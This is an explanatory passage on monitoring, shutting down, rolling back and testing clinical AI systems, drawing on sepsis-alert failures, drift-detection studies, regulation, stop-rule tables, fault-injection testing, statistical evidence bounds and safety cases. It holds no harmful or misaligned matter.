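Hundreds of American hospitals were using a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, before independent researchers showed in 2021 how poorly it worked. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Its AUC, the measure used in the kidney-transplant study, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. It raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and staff would have had to assess eight of those patients to find one with sepsis. It raised no alert for 67% of patients with sepsis.

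Much of the gap came from how Epic defined the outcome. It identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by recognising patients whom doctors have already begun to treat. A hospital that monitors a warning system should therefore count only warnings that come before the clinician responds.

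Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version did better than the old one in all four systems. When it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

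The score needed to catch that 60% was 14 in one health system and 37 in another. If the first system had used the second's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. These results also exclude some of the fastest cases, patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the system. More than 100 healthcare organisations still use the original model.

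### Detecting drift without diagnoses

Because diagnoses arrive late, researchers have tried to detect drift from inputs and outputs alone. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their software summarised each X-ray as a short list of numbers, combined this with the model's outputs, and tested whether recent X-rays differed as a group from older ones. It detected the first wave of COVID-19 with some delay, although the model's AUC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed.

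The model may have worked well on the new patients, or the average may have hidden a problem. In other experiments, the averages changed by less than 3% while results for individual findings changed more. A hospital that tracks accuracy should therefore check each important finding separately.

The test's sensitivity to drift depended heavily on the number of X-rays. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of men, the test could detect a 40% increase with 4,000 X-rays but never with 500. The example hospital takes 4,000 X-rays in 12 days, while a hospital that takes 500 a month would need eight months to take that many. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but for those aged 65 and over the increase had to reach 30%, and the researchers could not explain why.

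*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined which data shifts do harm and how to repair them. The study used the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. The shift detector needed only the model's outputs. At one hospital, it detected changes in the number of two kinds of blood test performed, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. An upgrade to a third blood test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift, so staff cannot assume that every new test will disrupt a model.

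The researchers then simulated retraining the model whenever the detector raised an alarm. This worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. They report that it raised the AUC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with not retraining, but that figure is hard to accept. Even if the original model's AUC had fallen to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, the retrained model would have had to reach 0.94, and the best result they give for any group of diseases is 0.87. The study also cannot show how updates would affect live care, because it used stored records from 2010 to 2020. Subasri and colleagues warn that a model can lose older patterns when it is retrained on data from recent patients.

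A drift alarm alone does not show that the model has become worse. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* distinguishes drift from a decline in the model's performance and examines which action each kind of alarm justifies. For the X-ray reader, the sensible response to a drift alarm is a larger audit that week, which can show whether the system has to stop.

### How many hospitals monitor their AI

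In 2024, 79% of American hospitals that used predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after installing them, and 58% did so for all or most. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% monitored their models at all, but this is probably the share that monitored all or most of them. It adds that most of these hospitals did not check continuously for drift. In a survey of 2,425 hospitals, 61% evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren’t testing their predictive AI models for bias*.

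These are hospitals' own accounts, and "monitoring" can mean very little. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports interviews with people who run such systems. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody monitored anything, and that the centre then settled on an annual check. At that frequency, the X-ray reader could exceed its bound for most of a year before anyone noticed.

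### A stopping procedure

After an alarm, people find reasons to wait. The backlog is long, the supplier thinks the misses are chance, and the head of department is away. The hospital therefore needs to fix the triggers before the system goes live and name the people who may act on them. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* likewise recommends that radiology departments give monitoring an owner and "stop rules". For the X-ray reader, the rules might look like this:

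| Trigger | Who may act | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| The status display goes blank or shows the wrong software version | Any radiographer or radiologist | All automatic clearance |
| A cleared film turns out to show a collapsed lung | The duty radiologist | Clearance of emergency films |
| A new scanner comes into use | The hospital's technical staff | Clearance of films from that scanner |
| The audit score passes its limit | The head of radiology, or the monitoring software if she has not acted within a day | All automatic clearance |

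Nobody listed in the table needs permission from the supplier, or proof that the AI caused harm, to stop the system. Some stops will turn out to be unnecessary, and the hospital should accept that, because staff who expect blame for a false alarm will hesitate next time.

A partial shutdown keeps some of the benefit, but it is safe only if the hospital knows where the fault lies. If the AI misses findings only on films from one scanner, the hospital can keep using it with the others. If the misses occur on films from every scanner, or nobody can tell where they occur, the hospital has to stop using the AI entirely. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* describes a similar range of responses, from review and recalibration to restriction and withdrawal, depending on the risk.

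Stopping the system completely sends about 83 more films a day to the radiologists, or nearly three hours of reading. If they can read only 50 of these, the queue grows by 33 a day and reaches 1,000 in about a month. The plan therefore has to specify which films are read first and who will read the rest, for instance radiologists at a neighbouring hospital under an existing contract.

Everyone who relies on the results needs to know about the stop. A useful notice to family doctors covers when clearance stopped, how long reports will now take, which earlier reports are in doubt, and whom to call if they are worried about a patient. The screen should show "AI clearance off" rather than an empty space, because people who are used to the system may take an empty space as good news.

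The hardest part is finding the patients the system has already harmed. With an alarm limit of 2, the AI would have cleared about 9,300 films at the tripled miss rate and missed about 28 findings before the alarm. The audit would have found three or four of them, and the other 24 or so patients would still believe their X-rays were normal.

Reading all 9,300 films would take about 310 hours, so the hospital needs to narrow the search. The last date on which the audit score was zero is a rough estimate of when the problem began. If a software update or a new scanner arrived around then, the radiologists can start with the films it affected, then move on to those the AI cleared with the least confidence. They can do this only if the system has recorded the time, scanner, software version and confidence score for every film.

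### When staff depend on the system

*Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review, mentions a widely used sepsis alert that a hospital had to switch off during the COVID-19 pandemic because the alert could not adapt to changes in the patient population. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021, Finlayson and colleagues identified the alert as Epic's model and the hospital as the University of Michigan's, which deactivated it in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. The model only gave advice, so doctors and nurses could go back to recognising sepsis themselves. But it failed when the hospital was under the most pressure. The same can happen with the X-ray reader, because an epidemic that causes the AI to make mistakes also gives radiologists more X-rays to read.

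Staff may also be less able to do the work than before the AI arrived. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had begun to use AI in colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.

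The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, so the fall may have other causes. Even so, a hospital cannot assume that care will return to its earlier standard when it switches off an AI. It should plan for slower and less accurate reading at first, and perhaps assign a second reader to the most urgent films.

### Rollback, repair and silent running

The quickest repair is rollback, which means reinstalling the previous version. This works when an update caused the fault, but not when the patients or scanners have changed, because the old version will receive the same films. The hospital also has to restore the old threshold, since a score of 0.99 may not indicate the same risk in both versions.

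The four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues kept Epic's old model running in the background after switching to the new one. This let the researchers compare the two on the same patients, and would have made a rollback easy. But the old model's AUC was only 0.65 to 0.84, so going back would have meant worse warnings. For some systems, clinicians working without AI are a better fallback than an older version.

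If rollback doesn't help, the supplier can change the threshold, recalibrate the scores or retrain the model. Retraining is particularly risky for warning systems. In the earlier example, 30 patients stayed well because doctors acted on the warnings, but the records list them simply as patients who stayed well. A model retrained on those records may rate similar patients as low risk and stop warning about them.

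Before a repaired system affects care again, the hospital can run it silently. The AI processes every film and records its answer, but nobody sees the answer and radiologists read every film. Each month this yields about 2,500 films that the AI would have cleared, all with a radiologist's report, compared with 300 from the audit. With a warning system, nobody acts on the warnings during silent running, so treatment prompted by a warning can't prevent the predicted event and make the warning look false. Silent running can't show how staff will respond to the AI. The radiologists' reports also contain errors, so a second radiologist should check the cases where the AI and the report disagree.

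The conditions for restart should be as definite as those for stopping. The hospital might require that:

- staff have found the cause of the failure, or have restricted the system so that the cause cannot affect patients
- the miss rate in silent running is within the bound, overall and for each large group of patients
- the review of affected patients has reached everyone at high risk
- someone who did not carry out the repair has approved the restart
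- radiologists remain available to take the work back for the first few weeks

If nobody finds the cause, the hospital could still restart the system on a small share of films, with a larger audit. Statisticians sometimes restart a CUSUM at half its alarm limit after a repair. With a limit of 2, the score would start at 1, and a single early miss would set off the alarm.

### Change control plans and the rules after sale

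A supplier cannot always release a repair as soon as it is ready. In the United States, a significant change to an approved or cleared device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the agency to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks that such plans for AI include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

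The X-ray reader's plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on films from new scanners. The protocol could require at least 99% sensitivity on a fixed set of test films and no loss of sensitivity in any patient group. Only a version that met both requirements could go to hospitals without a new submission. Extending the system to children would fall outside the plan because it would change the intended use. The plan speeds up repairs, but hospitals still have to detect when the system needs repair.

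US monitoring rules rely heavily on incident reports. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, and hospitals must report such deaths within ten working days. Incident reports are better at catching a pump that delivers a tenfold overdose than an X-ray reader whose miss rate gradually rises from 1 to 3 per 1,000, because each miss looks like an ordinary oversight. The FDA can require further surveillance of particular devices, but *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after deployment.

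The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to have a plan for collecting data on each device in use and to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer needs something like a control chart to notice such a rise. The proposed reform of device law may alter these duties.

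The AI Act will add duties for high-risk devices from August 2028. Article 72 will require manufacturers to systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes dividing this work into technical monitoring (such as drift and error rates), clinical monitoring (such as late diagnoses and overrides) and organisational monitoring (such as staff training). Hospitals will have to monitor systems according to the manufacturer's instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the manufacturer. The Act also allows a form of advance approval, under which changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not require a new assessment if the manufacturer defined them at the first one.

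These rules leave a gap because the manufacturer knows how the model works but cannot see the patients' later diagnoses, while the hospital has the diagnoses but may not have access to the scores. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that they set out in the purchase contract who does what. For the X-ray reader, the contract should state who pays for reading the 300 audit films, who receives the results, and how soon the manufacturer must tell the hospital about a fault found at another hospital.

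## Testing whether the controls work

An accurate model can have a stop button that fails, and measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem. Suppose the supplier of the X-ray reader tests the stop command with a unit test, which runs one piece of software on its own, and the status changes to "stopped" every time. In the hospital, the reader passes its reports to a records system that sends them out every 15 minutes. Although both programs work as their developers intended, pressing stop only prevents the reader from clearing more films, and the records system still sends the waiting reports to family doctors.

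A control can also work correctly without changing anything for patients. In Copenhagen, dispatchers received the AI's cardiac-arrest alerts but did not recognise significantly more cases. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of healthcare AI safety, concludes that researchers know much less about whether safeguards work than about where the hazards are.

### Verification and validation

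*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) distinguishes verification, which concerns the product itself, from validation, which concerns how well the product fits its intended purpose. The stop command passed verification on the supplier's computers, but it would fail validation in the hospital because it would not fulfil its purpose of keeping doubtful reports away from doctors.

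ISO/IEC TS 8200, the controllability specification, recommends both for every move to a target state, such as "clearance off". It counts a control as effective only if the control works as intended, acts through the right control points and has acceptable side effects. A stop command that deletes half-processed films would therefore fail. Verification includes functional tests, such as whether the stop command stops the reader, and non-functional tests, such as how quickly it does so on a busy network.

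TS 8200 also lists retrospective validation. In medical manufacturing, this term usually means judging a process already in use by its records. For the X-ray reader, the hospital could check a year of logs for how long each real stop took and whether any report went out afterwards.

### Triggering controls and injecting faults

Testing starts with triggering each control on purpose. Staff send the X-ray reader a knee film, a child's film and a blank image, all under invented patients' names, and check that each one reaches a radiologist. They press stop at different points while it is processing films. They also check the family doctor's inbox, because the status display may show "stopped" while reports are still going out.

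One successful test is weak evidence that a stop command is reliable. Testers need 59 successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the command fails less than 5% of the time, and 299 to show that it fails less than 1% of the time. Software can run these tests overnight on a copy of the system, but the testers need to vary the conditions, because 299 successes on a quiet network are little evidence that the command will work on a busy one.

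The next step is fault injection, which means deliberately causing failures to see how the system responds. Testers remove the patient's age from a file, delay messages, fill the disk and unplug the network cable. A lost connection matters most, because a stop command sent over the network cannot arrive. One solution is to let the reader clear films only while it receives a regular signal from the hospital. If the signal is absent for ten seconds, as it would be with the cable unplugged, the reader stops clearing films.

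Testers should also interrupt the stop itself. ISO/IEC note that a system that fails to reach a new state may return to its original one. The X-ray reader's original state is automatic clearance, so it could resume clearing X-rays if a stop fails halfway. Faults also occur together. A power cut, for example, might disable both the network and the queue-length alarm. Twelve faults make only 66 possible pairs, so testers can try them all.

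Testers can use simulated patients to test language models. The company Ufonia tests its history-taking system by having a second language model play the patient (AI Engineer, 2026). This lets the company try dangerous scenarios without exposing anyone to them. However, this is the developer's own account, given in a talk, and a simulated patient may mention symptoms that a real one would leave out.

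### Timing the handover and rehearsing a shutdown

Once the software works, the hospital has to test whether staff can take over from it in time. It should time each handover from the start of the fault until the patient is receiving safe treatment, so that any delay in the alarm is included. The slowest handovers are more informative than the average. If nurses take over a simulated noradrenaline pump 20 times and average two minutes, three of those handovers may still have taken longer than the three minutes a patient can wait.

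*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* is the protocol for a simulation study that will measure time to recognition and time to action separately. Measuring them separately helps show what to fix. If nurses are slow to recognise the problem, the hospital should improve the alarm or the display. If they recognise it quickly but act slowly, they may need more practice or a simpler way to set the dose by hand.

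A shutdown rehearsal tests the whole department. The hospital switches off automatic clearance, and radiologists read the films instead. Someone records how long it takes for everyone to find out, how many films miss their deadline, and whether the neighbouring hospital accepts the overflow as its contract requires. The rehearsal might also reveal outdated information, such as an emergency contact who has retired. At least one rehearsal should take place at night, because a fully staffed afternoon rehearsal shows little about how the department would cope with fewer staff.

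The hospital then runs the AI silently on real cases before letting it clear any films. This can test the automatic controls, such as the input gate, but not how clinicians respond to the outputs. Festor and colleagues tested their safety limits for the AI Clinician only on stored records, and called this approach necessary but not sufficient. The hospital should complete these steps before it puts the system into use and measures errors and patient outcomes.

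### Proving the chest X-ray bound

The hospital's bound allows 1 clinically important miss per 1,000 cleared films. Suppose radiologists fully check n cleared films and find no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the bound with 95% confidence, the hospital needs enough films that a system missing 1 per 1,000 would produce no misses at most 5% of the time:

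0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

In the earlier test of thresholds, the stricter one cleared 2,500 films and missed two findings. That looks like 0.8 per 1,000, which is within the bound. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁵⁰⁰ + 2500p(1 − p)²⁴⁹⁹ + (2500 × 2499 / 2)p²(1 − p)²⁴⁹⁸ = 0.05

The solution is about 2.5 per 1,000, which is above the permitted 1 per 1,000, so the result does not show that the system meets the bound. A system that missed 2 per 1,000 would do at least this well about one time in eight. The hospital also chose the threshold using these same films, so the system will probably do worse on new ones. To show that the system meets the bound, the hospital needs to test it on films it did not use to choose the threshold.

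Each miss raises the number of films needed:

| Misses found | Cleared films needed to support the bound | Reading time at two minutes a film |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 | about 4,750 | 158 hours |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 210 hours |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 350 hours |
| 12 | about 19,500 | 650 hours |

The hospital has to choose a row before it starts. If it keeps adding films until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The smallest test is also hard to pass. A system that misses 0.5 per 1,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of reading 3,000 films without a miss. With 19,500 films and up to 12 misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 80%.

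During silent running, the AI would clear about 2,500 films a month, so collecting 3,000 would take five weeks and collecting 19,500 nearly eight months. The double-reading study showed that the radiologist's ordinary report is an incomplete check, so the hospital also needs a second reader and, ideally, later scans and diagnoses. If the checkers recognise only four in five misses, they need to check about 3,750 films without finding one, instead of 3,000.

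Proof for a single patient group takes even longer. If a group accounts for 10% of cleared films, the hospital has to clear 30,000 films to collect 3,000 from that group, which takes a year. Hospitals that use the same software version and threshold could pool their films if their patients and scanners are similar.

### When several checks miss the same errors

Suppose a clinic checks AI-written messages with a drug lookup, a second language model and a clinician, and each catches 90% of harmful errors. If their failures are independent, the share of errors that gets past all three is:

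0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Now suppose that 5% of all errors are invisible to all three checks, and that each check catches 90% of the rest. The share that gets through is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

That is about 5%, or roughly 50 times as many. If 10 in 1,000 drafts contain a harmful error, about one message in 2,000 would harm a patient or put her at risk, instead of one in 100,000. Improving each check to catch 99% of the visible errors would hardly help, because the invisible 5% would remain. Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal the problem, since each would still catch about 86% of all errors.

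Checks can share a blind spot for several reasons:

- They rely on the same incomplete record. If nobody recorded the woman's methotrexate, and she doesn't name it, all three checks may pass the message about trimethoprim.
- Two models learned from the same data, or from reports by radiologists who had overlooked the same kind of tumour.
- The specification leaves something out. Neither of two X-ray models will look for a misplaced feeding tube if it is on neither list.
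- They depend on the same sensor, network or power supply.
- People rely on the other checks. A clinician who knows that two programs have passed a draft may read it less carefully.

The clinic can look for shared failures by sending the same known errors through all the checks together, without telling the clinicians which drafts contain them, and intercepting the messages before they reach patients. If 5% of errors get past every check, a test with 60 errors has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. But this works only if the 60 include errors of that kind, and testers who invent them may overlook the same kinds of errors as the people who designed the checks. Complaints, incident reports and other hospitals' mistakes are better sources of test errors.

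When the clinic finds a shared blind spot, it needs a check that uses different information. It could ask the patient to photograph her tablets, or look up what her pharmacy dispensed. If the new check caught 90% of the errors the other checks cannot detect, the total share of errors getting through would fall from about 5% to about 0.6%.

### A safety case for an AI that reads prostate biopsies

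This evidence is easier to judge when it is connected to a claim. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957.

For the X-ray reader, one claim in the argument might be that no automatic report reaches a doctor more than a minute after a stop order. The evidence would be the triggered stops, the tests with the cable unplugged and the last rehearsal. The claim might also depend on the records system being able to recall waiting reports. If that assumption is written down, the IT department will know that replacing the records system means testing the stop again. *Artificial intelligence in health care* also describes exposing hidden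 assumptions as a benefit of safety cases.

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) works through a real example, Paige Prostate Suite at one NHS site. The software marks suspected cancer on digital biopsy slides and suggests a grade, and a pathologist makes the diagnosis. It already had regulatory approval in Britain, but that approval could not cover every way a hospital might connect and use it.

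The team mapped the route from biopsy to diagnosis, then asked, for each step, what would happen if the information was missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. They identified eight hazards, including a missed cancer, a false alarm, a mark in the wrong place and a delayed result. For each hazard, they listed causes and controls and rated the probability and severity of harm.

The hospital had introduced one possible cause by withholding patients' identities from the Paige software to protect their privacy. Other software removed the identities before analysis and reconnected the results to patients afterwards. A fault in this process could attach a result to the wrong patient, even if the AI had read the slide correctly. To control this risk, the team gave each patient a unique link in the laboratory's system, through which the pathologist opens the result. Testing the model alone could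 not have found this hazard, because the hazard did not exist until the hospital connected the software.

For seven of the eight hazards, the table of controls lists both training for pathologists and an instruction that they make the final decision. Both depend on the pathologist noticing the error, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that this often fails. The ratings are judgements such as "low" and "medium", with no measured failure rate for each control. Two of the seven researchers work for Paige, which gives a hospital another reason to check the ratings against its own experience.

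Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that robust evidence that they work is lacking, and that organisations adopt them largely because they seem reasonable. They also warn that a safety case can become mere paperwork, as investigators found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006. A hospital can reduce this risk by asking someone outside the project to look for the weakest claim, and by updating the case whenever the model, the data or the conditions of use change.

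### Evaluating the model and its surroundings together

Alex John London, the philosopher who argued for validation over explanation, later co-wrote *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which proposes that evaluators judge a model together with the practices around it. The paper calls this combination an "intervention ensemble" and compares it to a drug, which helps only the right patients at the right dose and on the right schedule.

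In their framework, McCradden and colleagues ask for six things: a defined use, a task with a plausible link to patient benefit, a performance threshold, results for different patient groups, the conditions and limits of use, and a plan for monitoring. They applied it to IDx-DR, an autonomous system that screens for diabetic eye disease. The evidence on accuracy was good. In a trial at ten primary care sites, where staff had four hours of training, the system exceeded the minimum sensitivity and specificity that the researchers had set in advance. But McCradden and colleagues found no published monitoring plan, and when they wrote, nobody had directly tested whether the system helped patients reach a specialist sooner or keep more of their sight.

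Another of their examples is Sepsis Watch, a sepsis warning system that relied heavily on nurses who urged care teams to respond to its warnings. A hospital that bought the same model without assigning nurses to this work would be using a different intervention, and the earlier results might not apply.

The proposal is also difficult to carry out because staffing and software, unlike a drug dose, vary between hospitals, so each hospital has to repeat part of the evaluation. The six elements include monitoring but no separate test of stopping the system and handing its work back, which evaluators should add for a system that acts without approval. McCradden and colleagues have not tested whether their framework improves care.

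### What trials can show

A randomised trial compares patients treated with the whole system to similar patients treated without it, so it can reveal effects that component tests don't measure, such as longer waits or clinicians checking less carefully because they trust the software. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues found that two-fifths of AI prediction tools tested in trials did no better than standard care. In the 2026 trial of AI Consult in Kenya, experts rated decisions more highly when clinicians had the tool, but patients' outcomes did not clearly improve.

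Detecting such improvements takes many patients. If treatment fails in 2% of patients under ordinary care, a trial needs about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. Even in a trial that large, staff may never need to press the stop button, so the trial cannot replace the tests of rare faults.

Most trials also compare AI with no AI, which does not show which controls helped. To test a single control, researchers could give every clinic the same AI and add the control in half of them, chosen at random. The control might be to send every message from a patient on methotrexate to a pharmacist. If serious errors fell only in the clinics that did this, the control would be worth the pharmacists' time.

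### What a buyer should ask for

A hospital can put most of this into its purchasing requirements. It should ask the supplier for:

- the safety case and the hazard log, which lists the known hazards and their controls. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) notes that the NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require both
- test records for each control, with the software version, the number of attempts and every failure
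- the numbers behind any error rate, including how many cases the system answered, how many of those someone fully checked, and the upper confidence limit
- results for all the checks together on the same set of errors
- the slowest stops and handovers as well as the average ones
- details of any trial, including who responded to the AI's outputs and how much time they had

The contract should let the hospital trigger the controls, unplug the connections and rehearse a shutdown on its own premises before accepting the system. It should also specify which later changes require new tests, so that nobody has to negotiate this after an update. If the supplier can offer only an accuracy figure, the hospital could still use the X-ray reader to put urgent films at the top of the list, as long as a radiologist reads every film. During that time, it could collect the evidence needed for automatic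 clearance.
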